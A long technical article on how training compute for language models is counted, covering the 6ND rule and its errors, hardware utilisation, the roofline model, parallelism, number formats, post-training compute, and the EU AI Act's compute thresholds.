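The core has 1.5 billion parameters. The other layers have another 1.5 billion, and an embedding table of 0.5 billion also serves as the output layer. Not counting attention, the whole model takes about 100 billion FLOPs per token in the forward pass and 56 billion in the backward pass, a backward-to-forward ratio of 0.56. The total of 156 billion is 45 FLOPs per parameter, while the 6ND rule would give 21 billion per token, less than a seventh as many. Over the 795 billion training tokens, the total is 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, compared with 1.7 ×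 10²² under the 6ND rule.

A standard model with 26 billion parameters would need the same 156 billion FLOPs per token, but Geiping and colleagues compare their model to one with 32 billion parameters. They used activation recomputation, and repeating the last eight iterations would raise the equivalent size to 30 billion. Attention would account for some of the remaining gap.

Several papers use a corrected version of the 6ND rule. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025) counts a parameter each time the model uses it and gives the total as (6N₁ + 2N₂)D, where N₁ counts the uses with a backward pass and N₂ counts the uses without one. *Parcae* (2026) uses the same formula with the subscripts swapped.

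A common choice is to backpropagate through half of the iterations, which gives the core a ratio of 1:1. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that this saves about 30 percent of the training FLOPs per token. The formula gives the same figure for eight iterations if half of the parameters are in the core.

Stopping the backward pass early makes the gradients inaccurate, because they ignore how the earlier iterations affected the loss. *Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the saved compute makes up for this inaccuracy in nearly 600 training runs, with models of 58 to 919 million parameters and up to 16 iterations. When the number of iterations was fixed, stopping early gave better results, since the saved compute could go into a larger model and more data. When the number of iterations could also be chosen, running fewer iterations and backpropagating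 through all of them worked better.

For example, four iterations with one in the backward pass take 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12 FLOPs per core parameter, the same as two iterations with both in the backward pass. According to the formula that Xiong and colleagues fitted, the core is as useful as an ordinary block with 1.36 times its parameters in the first case and 1.91 times in the second. The choice matters much less for the settings that Geiping and colleagues used, 32 iterations with eight in the backward pass. Sixteen iterations with all 16 in the backward pass would take the same 96 FLOPs per core parameter, and the formula gives 2.94 times for 16 iterations and 2.87 times for 32, although 32 is outside the range of the experiments.

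The formula also implies that not looping is best when developers can choose the model's size freely. Looping mainly saves parameters. A 344-million-parameter model with two full iterations slightly outperformed a 471-million-parameter model without looping, but used 8 percent more compute.

### Training without a full backward pass

Direct feedback alignment computes a gradient for each weight matrix but doesn't pass gradients down from layer to layer, the reverse of what LoRA does for its frozen weights. It multiplies the error at the output by a fixed random matrix and sends the result straight to every layer. Training can still work because the weights gradually adapt to the random matrix. The forward product and the weight gradient each take two FLOPs per parameter per token, so the ratio is 1:1.

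Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, tested whether direct feedback alignment reduces the compute needed for training. They trained language models of 57 to 509 million parameters with both methods on 30 billion tokens. Ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 15 percent with backpropagation but only 9 percent with direct feedback alignment. The compute saved per step did not make up for the worse learning at any amount of total compute, even when they counted only the 2ND operations of the forward pass.

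Their accounting already favoured the alternative by counting only four FLOPs for it. To get better results, they used ordinary backpropagation inside each Transformer block and the random matrix only between blocks. By the weight counts for a standard layer, this restores three-quarters of the skipped work, so the true figure was about 5.5 FLOPs. The result covers one method and fairly small models, but the gap widened with scale.

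**Zeroth-order optimisation** uses no backward pass. A simple version, used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction and computes the loss, then does the same in the opposite direction. The difference between the two losses shows whether the loss rises or falls along that line, and the program moves the weights accordingly. The two forward passes take four FLOPs per parameter per token, a third fewer than training with backpropagation, but they measure the slope in only one direction, while backpropagation finds it for every weight.

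The method's main advantage is that it uses less memory, because it has no activations to save. *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) therefore considers it for small devices. It can work for fine-tuning, where a good update may depend on relatively few directions. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that earlier work achieved results comparable to full fine-tuning, but found methods with only two evaluations per update unsuitable for training a language model from scratch.

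**Evolution strategies** try many random changes to the weights and move towards those that perform best. If P candidates each process the same batch, a step takes 2P FLOPs per parameter per token, which exceeds backpropagation's six when P is greater than three. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* needed large populations to train from scratch. Giving each candidate different data lowers the count to two FLOPs per parameter per token processed, but makes each candidate's score less reliable.

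*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of parameters, as an alternative to reinforcement learning. This makes the approach a practical option for fine-tuning, but doesn't show that it takes fewer FLOPs. For training from scratch, the evidence so far is that methods that use less compute per step need more compute overall.

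### Errors from the 6ND rule

The table compares 6ND, where N is the number of stored parameters, with the FLOPs that the hardware performs. The rows for selective recomputation and FlashAttention are for the GPT-3-sized model and include attention and the output layer. Most of the error in those rows comes from attention itself, which 6ND omits, and only a small part comes from recomputation.

| Method | Backward-forward ratio | FLOPs per parameter per token | 6ND compared with the true total |
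|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2 | 6 | correct |
| LoRA | 1 | 4 | 50% too high |
| Full recomputation | 3 | 8 (algorithmic: 6) | 25% too low (algorithmic: correct) |
| LoRA with full recomputation | 2 | 6 (algorithmic: 4) | correct (algorithmic: 50% too high) |
| Selective recomputation, 2,048 tokens | 2.03 | 6.2 | 4% too low |
| FlashAttention, 2,048 tokens | 2.01 | 6.1 | 2% too low |
| FlashAttention, 131,072 tokens | 2.24 | 12.2 | 51% too low |
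| Looped model, r = 32 and k = 8 | 0.56 | 45 | 87% too low |
| Direct feedback alignment | 1 | 4 | 50% too high |
| Zeroth-order, two forward passes | no backward pass | 4 | 50% too high |
| Evolution strategies, P candidates on the same batch | no backward pass | 2P | 3/P of the true total |

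## From a count of operations to time on a machine

Dividing a training run's FLOPs by the speed of the machine gives the time the run takes:

**time = algorithmic FLOPs / (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)**

Peak FLOP/s is the speed that the manufacturer advertises for one chip, and utilisation is the fraction of it that the run achieves.

Beam, the mixture-of-experts model from Reflection, has about 22.6 billion active parameters, excluding its input embedding table. It trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the 6ND rule gives 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The run used 6,144 NVIDIA B300 chips, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At that peak rate, the chips would have finished in 2.7 days, but the run took 21.9 days.

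Low utilisation accounts for most of the difference. It was 21 percent during steady training and 18 percent on average. The average was lower because the run restarted 103 times and typically took 34 minutes after each restart to return to 90 percent of its normal speed. At 18 percent, the formula gives 15 days.

Reflection also reports a *goodput* of 77 percent, meaning that 16.9 of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the final model. The other five days went to failures, restarts, repeated steps, and other uses of the cluster. The formula's 15 days is still about a tenth below the productive time, perhaps because averaging utilisation over steps gives too little weight to the slow ones. Over the whole 21.9 days, the chips achieved about 12 percent of their peak. An estimate of calendar time from a FLOP count should therefore use a utilisation closer to 12 percent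 than to 21.

### Two measures of utilisation

Engineers usually report *model FLOPs utilisation* (MFU), which counts only algorithmic FLOPs. They multiply the tokens processed per second by the algorithmic FLOPs per token, then divide by the combined peak speed of the chips. Meta's LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters takes about 4.06 × 10¹¹ training FLOPs per token, including attention. Meta reported 380 tokens per second on each A100 chip, or 1.54 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The A100's peak is 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so Hagemann and colleagues put the MFU at 49 percent.

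*Hardware FLOPs utilisation*, unlike MFU, counts the operations that a program repeats to save memory. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues at Google introduced MFU in *PaLM* (2022), and reported 46.2 percent MFU and 57.8 percent hardware utilisation for their largest model. The second figure is 1.25 times the first. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise that ratio to 1.33, so Google's program apparently repeated about three-quarters of the forward pass.

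Hagemann and colleagues prefer MFU because measured hardware speed depends on the system and the implementation. Repeating more of the forward pass can raise hardware utilisation, but MFU rises only if the run processes more tokens per second.

The FLOP count and the utilisation figure have to follow the same convention. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM project estimates training time as 8ND divided by the number of chips times the speed each one achieves. Both the count and the speed include repeated operations. Using 6ND, which excludes them, with the same speed would make the estimated time a quarter too short.

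Published values of MFU vary widely. The NVIDIA study *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes 35 to 50 percent as the healthy range, but found an average of 25 percent across 608 training jobs in 2025.

| Training run | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 18 billion parameters | 256 A100 | 34% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 2,048 A100 | 49% |
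| LLaMA-style, 13 billion, best setting found by Hagemann and colleagues | 64 A100 | 70.5% |
| NVIDIA's 608 jobs, average | 8 to 5,888 H100 | 25% |
| Beam, steady training | 6,144 B300 | 21% |
| Beam, later training on 32,000-token contexts | B300 | 13.7% |
| Beam, later training on 512,000-token contexts | B300 | 7.7% |

A low percentage on a new chip can still mean a high speed. Beam's 21 percent comes to about 470 trillion FLOP/s per chip, more than twice what the A100s achieved at 70.5 percent. Hagemann and colleagues also measured the record 70.5 percent in a test of only ten training steps, excluding the first, while Beam's training lasted weeks.

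Beam's long-context MFU figures are low partly because Reflection counts six FLOPs per active parameter and leaves out attention. The omission hardly matters in the main run, where attention made up about 2 percent of the FLOPs because tokens could attend only to their own document. But if a single document filled a 512,000-token context, and nine layers had no attention window, attention would take about 1.3 times as many FLOPs as the weights. Including it would raise the MFU from 7.7 to about 18 percent.

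### Memory and the roofline model

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching them often takes longer than the arithmetic. The *roofline model* estimates both times and takes the larger:

**time = max(FLOPs / peak FLOP/s, bytes / memory bandwidth)**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can read or write. The model assumes that the chip can fetch data and do arithmetic at the same time, so it gives a lower limit on the running time.

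Which of the two times is larger depends on an operation's *operational intensity*, the number of FLOPs it performs for each byte it accesses. Each chip has a *ridge point*, its peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. An operation whose intensity is below the ridge point takes as long as its memory accesses, and one whose intensity is above it takes as long as its arithmetic.

Hestness and colleagues based their projections on a chip similar to NVIDIA's V100, with 15.67 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 898 billion bytes per second. Its ridge point is 17.4 FLOPs per byte. Multiplying 1 row or 128 rows of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix would take this long on it:

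| | 1 row | 128 rows |
|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 34 million | 4.3 billion |
| Bytes | 67 million | 71 million |
| FLOPs per byte | 0.5 | 60 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 2 µs | 274 µs |
| Time for the memory access | 75 µs | 79 µs |
| **Roofline estimate** | **75 µs** | **274 µs** |

With one row, the chip does arithmetic for only 3 percent of the time. Processing 128 rows requires 128 times as much arithmetic but takes less than four times as long.

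For b rows and a square weight matrix of width h, with four bytes per number, the operational intensity is

**bh / (2h + 4b) FLOPs per byte**

The arithmetic intensity cannot exceed b/2, however wide the matrix is, so a larger model can't make up for a very small batch. At a width of 4,096, the batch needs 36 rows to pass the ridge point.

A training step contains many operations with different intensities, so memory can still limit many of them when the average intensity reaches the ridge point. Hestness and colleagues lost 40 percent of the achievable speed for this reason when they chose a language model's batch size to bring the average to the ridge point. For recurrent networks, they recommend a batch about 1.5 times as large.

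### Few FLOPs, much time

Operations that contribute almost nothing to the FLOP count can take up a large part of the running time. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, timed the training of one layer of BERT, a Transformer encoder, on V100 chips with PyTorch:

| Type of operation | Share of FLOPs | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products | 99.80% | 61.0% |
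| Softmax and normalisation | 0.17% | 25.5% |
| Operations on single entries, such as ReLU | 0.03% | 13.5% |

The operations other than matrix products made up 0.2 percent of the FLOPs but took 39 percent of the time. Per FLOP, they took about 300 times as long as the matrix products. They do very little arithmetic on each number they read, so they fall far below the ridge point.

One remedy is *fusion*, which combines several operations into one program so that intermediate results stay in the chip's fast memory. Ivanov and colleagues fused operations and changed how the program arranged data in memory, which let them train the layer 1.3 times as fast as PyTorch with the same number of algorithmic FLOPs.

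The 39 percent was measured on 2020 software. FlashAttention has since fused the softmax with the matrix products around it, and Reflection fused many of Beam's smaller operations. But even in 2026, replacing a single normalisation program shortened Beam's training steps by 10 percent. The old program had occupied so much of each chip that it delayed communication with the other chips.

### Splitting a model across chips

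Hestness and colleagues worked through the case of a very large recurrent language model, which they wanted to train on 77 billion words in about a week. One pass through the data takes about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and this number stays the same in every row of the table:

| Setup | Chips | Days | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofline estimate | 1 | 2,707 | 80% |
| Caches modelled | 1 | 4,671 | 46% |
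| Batch split across chips | 512 | 11.1 | 38% |
| Batch split across chips | 1,024 | 6.2 | 34% |
| Batch and layers split | 2,048 | 7.2 | 14.5% |

The 80 percent is an assumption about the best that existing chips could achieve. The roofline estimate also assumes that the chip reads each matrix only once. Allowing for the repeated reads that large matrices need lowers the estimated utilisation to 46 percent. On hardware the researchers could test, this correction reduced the largest prediction error from 42 to 15 percent.

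Splitting the batch is called *data parallelism*. Each chip has a copy of the whole model and processes its own examples. The chips then exchange gradients so that every copy makes the same update. The exchange takes time, which lowers utilisation to 38 percent with 512 chips and 34 percent with 1,024.

Data parallelism alone can't work because each copy of the model needs 126 gigabytes of memory and a chip has only 32. The researchers therefore split the layers of each copy across four chips, and moved part of the embedding table to chips with spare memory so that everything fit. But chips that hold different layers have to wait for each other's results, so training on 2,048 chips is only 1.5 times as fast as on 512, and utilisation drops to 14.5 percent.

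These are projections for a type of model that Transformers have largely replaced, but recent measurements also show how much the division of work matters. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 16 A100 chips with two software frameworks, and let an AI agent try 15 configurations for each. The best training step took 0.44 seconds in Megatron-LM and 1.50 seconds in TorchTitan. With TorchTitan's best division of work, Megatron-LM took 1.3 seconds, so most of the gap came from the configuration. Within Megatron-LM, the search cut the step time by a factor of up to 19.

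Communication between chips was a large part of the problem. Each machine had four chips joined by fast links, but the network between machines was much slower. In a simulation based on the recorded runs, doubling the number of chips that share fast links cut the step time for this model by 54 percent. Two larger training jobs, on 128 and 256 chips, gained less than 4 percent because arithmetic took up most of their time.

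### Checking the count against the hardware

MFU is only as accurate as the FLOP formula behind it. Pedersen and colleagues checked MFU against counters inside NVIDIA's chips, which record the share of time the matrix-multiplication units are active. They multiplied this share by the chip's actual clock speed as a fraction of its maximum to estimate utilisation without any information about the model.

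The advertised peak is the chip's throughput at its maximum clock speed. An H100 can perform 132 × 4,096 FLOPs per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 trillion FLOP/s at 1,830 million cycles per second. During a long series of large matrix products, however, limits on power and temperature held one H100 to an average of 1,352 million cycles per second. At that speed, the chip could reach at most 74 percent of its advertised peak, even if it computed on every cycle.

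**Padding** makes the hardware do more operations than the formula 2mnp gives. The software divides a matrix product into tiles of fixed size and fills incomplete tiles with zeros. With tiles of 128 by 128, a 300-by-300 result needs nine tiles, which cover 384 by 384 entries, or 64 percent more than necessary. For square matrices, Pedersen and colleagues measured these increases:

| Matrix width | Average extra FLOPs | Largest |
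|---|---|---|
| 4,096 or more, a multiple of 128 | 2–3% | about 9% |
| 4,096 or more, any width | about 5% | about 12% |
| Below 512 | – | over 50% |

Large language models mostly use wide matrices with convenient dimensions, so padding usually causes only a small error. In tests on individual matrix products, correcting for padding brought the utilisation measured by the counters to within two percentage points of the true value in at least 95 percent of cases.

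The formulas caused larger errors. Across the 608 production jobs, the correlation between reported MFU and the counters was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 after excluding 82 jobs affected by two mistakes in Megatron-LM's FLOP-counting code.

One of these jobs trained a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters on 288 chips. Its reported MFU of 54.27 percent made it look like one of the most efficient jobs in the fleet, but the counters showed 25.58 percent. The model compressed each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts, but the formula still used 2,048, which made the FLOP count about three times too high. The corrected MFU was 18.45 percent, 7 points below the counters. Padding or repeated operations could explain some of that gap, but the study doesn't break it down.

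The other mistake involved a model that mixed several types of layer. The code counted every layer as attention plus an ordinary feed-forward block, and reported 24.51 percent where the counters showed 15.56 percent. After the correction, the code reported about 18 percent for later runs of a similar model, within one percentage point of the counters' figure.

Pedersen and colleagues describe another case, in which the reported utilisation of an image and video model was 26 percent but the counters measured 34 percent. The formula had left out activation recomputation, and including it raised the figure to 33 percent. By Google's definition, though, 26 percent was the correct MFU, and 33 percent was the hardware utilisation.

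Counters are a good check on a formula but can't replace it. They record every operation the matrix units perform, including padding and repeated work, so they can't show how many the model's mathematics required.

### Number formats

Using fewer bits per number makes a chip faster but doesn't change the algorithmic FLOP count. The H100's peak is about 495 trillion FLOP/s in TF32, a reduced-precision version of the 32-bit format, 989 trillion with 16 bits, and 1,978 trillion with 8 bits. At the same utilisation, each step to a lower precision would halve the training time.

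The actual gain is smaller. On NVIDIA's GB200, Pedersen and colleagues timed large matrix products in each format and compared them with TF32:

| Format | Speed-up in theory | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2× | 1.78× |
| 8-bit | 4× | 3.27× |
| 4-bit | 8× | 6.10× |

Part of the loss comes from scaling factors. Numbers with so few bits cover a narrow range, so the chip stores a scaling factor for each block of numbers and must also process these factors.

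Memory bandwidth also becomes the limit more often with 16-bit numbers. *Benchmarking TPU, GPU, and CPU Platforms for Deep Learning* (Wang, Wei and Brooks, 2019) lists the V100's 16-bit peak as 125 trillion FLOP/s, about eight times the 32-bit speed in the roofline example. The GPU's memory bandwidth is the same in both formats, so the ridge point rises from 17 to 139 FLOPs per byte. Halving the size of each number only doubles the operational intensity, so the product with 128 rows goes from 60 to 120 FLOPs per byte, below the new ridge point. Its estimated time falls from 274 to 40 microseconds, a speed-up of 6.9 instead of 8.

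Using fewer bits per number can also help more than the peak speeds suggest. Wang and colleagues point out that this leaves room in memory for larger batches, which tend to use the chip better.

The number format affects MFU because the hardware's peak speed, the denominator, differs between formats. Reflection used the 16-bit peak for Beam, although some sensitive calculations ran in 32 bits. For a run that mixes formats, Pedersen and colleagues calculate an effective peak from the time each part would take at the peak speed for its format. If half the FLOPs have a peak speed of P and half have a peak of 2P, the effective peak is about 1.33P, not the simple average of 1.5P, because the slower half takes twice as long.

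A higher MFU does not always mean faster training. One NVIDIA run used 6,144 GB200 chips and a mixture of 4-, 8- and 16-bit numbers. While debugging, the engineers sometimes switched to 16-bit numbers only. The FLOPs completed per second stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the chips' peak rate is lower at 16 bits.

### What depends on the hardware

Training time, unlike the algorithmic FLOP count, depends on the machine, and a chip's peak speed is a poor guide to it. Wang and colleagues trained the same Transformer on a V100 and on a board of Google's TPU v2 chips. The board trained the model 3.5 times as fast, although its peak speed was only 1.4 times as high (180 trillion FLOP/s against 125 trillion). Its memory bandwidth was 2.7 times as high. Across models, the TPU did better with large batches, while the V100 did better with small batches and the larger fully connected networks.

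Software can change the time just as much. Over seven months, updates to the TPU's software made some fully connected networks up to seven times faster on the same chips. In one of NVIDIA's robotics projects, a debugging option left on made the chips exchange extra messages at every step. Switching it off raised utilisation 2.5-fold.

Energy use varies too. Ivanov and colleagues estimated that their improvements could have saved more than 120 megawatt-hours in training GPT-3 without changing its algorithmic FLOPs. This figure is rough because they extrapolated it from the much smaller BERT. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022) note in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* that even on a single type of chip, a developer can trade power consumption against running time.

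Hardware also influences which models developers train. Reflection used attention heads of size 256 in early versions of Beam, but switched to 128 after finding an error in how a new version of FlashAttention handled size 256 on its chips. More programs supported 128, and it worked equally well in Reflection's experiments. With the total width fixed, head size doesn't affect the FLOP count, but the number of active experts and the context length do, and developers also choose those with particular chips in mind. A trend in the algorithmic FLOPs of published models therefore partly reflects the chips that were available, even though the count for a given model doesn't depend on the chip.

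### FLOPs as a measure of efficiency

A method that needs fewer FLOPs can take longer to run, although researchers often cite a lower FLOP count as evidence of efficiency. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the relationship between FLOPs and time using ResNet-50, an image classifier, on an A100. They replaced each large weight matrix with a product of two thinner ones, which reduced the FLOPs considerably but made the network slower. The thinner matrices required more memory access, and the chip had to start more separate programs. Removing the normalisation layers barely changed the FLOPs but greatly reduced the time.

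For single matrix products, time was proportional to FLOPs once the matrices were about 4,096 wide. With small matrices, time was sometimes unrelated to FLOPs, and some products took longer than others that needed more FLOPs. For the same number of FLOPs, normalisation could take ten times as long as other operations.

These results are a strong reason not to rank methods by FLOPs alone, particularly methods that replace large matrix products with many small operations. LoRA is another example, because it saves FLOPs but can make a training step slower.

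Hestness and colleagues meant algorithmic FLOPs to measure arithmetic, not running time. To estimate time, they combined the count with memory access, then accounted for caches and communication. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that training times from different papers are hard to compare, because each depends on the exact chips and software used.

The objection and the defence are compatible because they concern different claims. Researchers need to time a method to show that it trains faster, but they need only count its operations to show that it requires less arithmetic. The objection is weaker for large language models, because most of their FLOPs are in wide matrix products. It still applies to them, since the same Llama model took 3.4 times as long in one framework as in another.

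Part of what a FLOP count leaves out can be calculated without reference to a particular chip. In the ResNet-50 tests, the total size of every operation's inputs and outputs ranked the variants correctly by speed, which the FLOP count had not done. This total is nearly the same quantity as the algorithmic bytes accessed that Hestness and colleagues had defined three years earlier. The total was still too inaccurate to replace measuring running time.

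## Which computation belongs in a training total

The earlier formulas give the FLOPs for one token or one training step, but a training total also depends on which computation it includes. Developers usually begin with *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then fine-tune it on chosen examples and often apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They may also use other models to generate some of the training data, and run experiments whose weights are not used in the finished model.

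### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning all the weights takes as many FLOPs per token as pretraining, so its share of the total depends on the number of tokens. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated this share for Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Supervised fine-tuning took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 1 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ for pretraining. They had to guess how many examples were in each batch, but the share would still be small even if the guess were several times too low.

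### Reinforcement learning on generated text

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates its own training data by answering a set of problems. A program or another model scores the answers, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2N FLOPs. Training on that token takes another 6N. If a run trains on a fraction f of the tokens it generates, the cost per generated token is

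**(2 + 6f)N FLOPs**

The fraction can be well below 1 because developers often discard answers. For example, they may discard all the answers to a problem if every answer gets the same score, because comparing them provides no training signal.

Many methods also need extra forward passes for scoring. A reward model may rate each answer, or a frozen copy of the original model may compute the probability of the answer's tokens, which helps keep the trained model close to the original. Each pass by a model of the same size as the trained model adds 2N FLOPs per token.

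| FLOPs per generated token | f = 1 | f = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2N | 2N |
| Training, forward pass | 2N | 0.5N |
| Training, backward pass | 4N | N |
| **Total** | **8N** | **3.5N** |
| Share of forward passes | 50% | 71% |
| **Total with one scoring pass** | **10N** | **5.5N** |
| Share of forward passes | 60% | 82% |

With f = 0.25 and one scoring pass, the run takes 22N FLOPs for each token it trains on. Applying the 6ND rule to those tokens alone would miss almost three-quarters of the compute.

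The imbalance can be far larger when a system searches before it acts. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, explored many continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues put this search at about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs per move, 540 times the 10¹¹ FLOPs needed to train on the result.

Preference tuning can take very little compute by comparison. In one version, a model trains on pairs of better and worse answers already written by other models or an earlier copy of itself. For Tülu 405B, which was trained this way, Erben and colleagues count six FLOPs per parameter per token for training and two for a pass by the frozen reference model. For 150 million tokens, the total is 5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 0.001 percent of the compute used to train the underlying model.

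Developers rarely publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning. The study gives a figure for only one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which used about 20 percent of its compute for post-training. Post-training includes fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning used at most about 20 percent. Erben and colleagues warn that a single case may not be representative. They also write that they would not have expected such a large share a year earlier, which makes the figure a poor guide to models from late 2026.

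Generation may take a larger share of chip time than of FLOPs. A model generates each answer one token at a time, so each step processes only one row per answer in progress, and memory bandwidth often limits the speed, as in the roofline example. An estimate from chip-hours should therefore use a lower utilisation for generation than for training.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training data that a model has generated. A generator with M parameters uses about 2M FLOPs per token, and discarding samples increases the compute per token kept. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. If all the samples are equally long, generation takes about 20M FLOPs per token kept. If the generator and the trained model both have N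 parameters, that is more than three times the 6N FLOPs needed to train on the token once.

This may overstate the computation attributable to any one model, because a developer can reuse the data for several models or for more than one epoch.

In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns to match a "teacher" model's probabilities for each next token. If the teacher has T parameters and the student has S, each token takes

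**2T + 6S FLOPs**

In distillation, the teacher's forward passes take more FLOPs than training the student when the teacher is over three times as large. A 405-billion-parameter teacher takes 810 billion FLOPs per token and an 8-billion-parameter student takes 48 billion, so the teacher accounts for 94 percent of the total.

Including the teacher's own training would give every student of a frontier model a frontier-sized total, even if the distillation took a few days. But if we leave it out, the student may be much more capable than you would expect from its total.

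### Written rules

Epoch AI records pretraining and fine-tuning compute in separate columns of its database. A model's total covers pretraining, including that of any existing model used as a component. Epoch AI treats any distinct phase that starts from a pretrained model as fine-tuning, which would normally include reinforcement learning. This makes pretraining totals easier to compare, but anyone who wants the full training compute of a reasoning model has to add the two columns.

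The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, developers count compute that contributes directly to updating its parameters. To decide whether it may pose a "systemic risk", they count cumulative compute, which as a general rule means "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test for cumulative compute. They include an operation if it directly updates the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search meets the second condition because its games reflected how well the program played at that moment. The main differences are:

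| Computation | European Commission, cumulative | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other weight updates | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Included | Excluded if reusable |
| Generating public synthetic data | Excluded | Excluded |
| Forward passes of a frozen teacher | Not listed, but covered by the general rule | Included |
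| Training the teacher or a reward model | Excluded | Excluded, unless the models train each other |
| Training models that are later combined | Included | Partly included |
| Evaluations | Excluded | Excluded |
| Failed runs and experiments | Excluded | Excluded |

The Commission also excludes activation recomputation, so on that point its total is an algorithmic count.

The most important disagreement is over synthetic data. Erben and colleagues argue that reusable data is not specific to one model, and that an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote a text. These are good practical reasons to leave synthetic data generation out of the total. But Erben and colleagues also acknowledge that recital 111 of the AI Act names it among the activities that count, so the Commission's rule is closer to the law. The rule exempts public data, however, so the same dataset oddly adds to the total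 if the developer keeps it private but not if it is publicly accessible.

The rules also differ for combined models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOPs each and uses them as the experts in a larger model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, for a total of 10²⁵ FLOPs plus any further training. They admit that this could let a developer hide compute. The Commission would add up all ten and get 10²⁶ FLOPs.

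Both exclude failed runs and experiments because these help the finished model only through what people learn from them. This makes sense for a measure of one model's capabilities, but someone estimating how many chips a developer needs would have to add the excluded computation back.

### Formulas and permitted error

The Commission lets developers estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture. The hardware formula is the running-time formula from the previous section, rearranged:

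**C = N × L × H × U**

where N is the number of chips (not parameters, as elsewhere), L the duration in seconds, H the peak FLOP/s of one chip and U the average utilisation. The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in one forward and backward pass. For some large dense language models, the Commission accepts 6PD as an approximation, with P for the total number of parameters and D for training tokens. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

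The restriction to dense models is essential. For Beam, a mixture-of-experts model, using total instead of active parameters would raise the estimate from 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and wrongly place the model above the 10²⁵ threshold.

A footnote on when a dense model counts as "large" appears to contain a mistake. For attention to be negligible, it requires the number of *parameters* to be much larger than a twelfth of the context length, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' condition uses the model's *width*. If the condition uses parameters, practically every language model qualifies, even the GPT-3-sized model at a context of 131,072 tokens, where attention is far from negligible.

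The Commission illustrates the two methods with eight unnamed models. One has a billion parameters and used 370,000 H100 chip-hours. Assuming 50 percent utilisation, the Commission puts its training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOPs. That much compute implies about 108 trillion training tokens under the 6ND rule, three times as many as for any other model in the list. Utilisation was probably below 50 percent, or the chip-hours included other work, such as running a teacher model.

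Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions. This margin is narrow compared with Epoch AI's database, where even the label "Confident" means that the 90 percent interval extends a factor of three either way.

The margin is also strict given how much the two methods differ. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that hardware and parameter estimates differed by an average factor of 1.4. When two estimates differ by that much, the lower one is 29 percent below the higher, which is within the margin if the developer reports the higher figure, but the higher one is 40 percent above the lower, which is outside the margin if the developer reports the lower figure. Erben and colleagues recommend calculating both estimates and taking their geometric mean.

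### The legal thresholds

The Commission normally considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOPs and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much computation to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's earlier proposal set the figure at 10²².

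The criterion is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOPs. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

The AI Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

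Developers have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will. The Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the main pretraining run starts, so they also have to forecast the computation they will use for reinforcement learning later.

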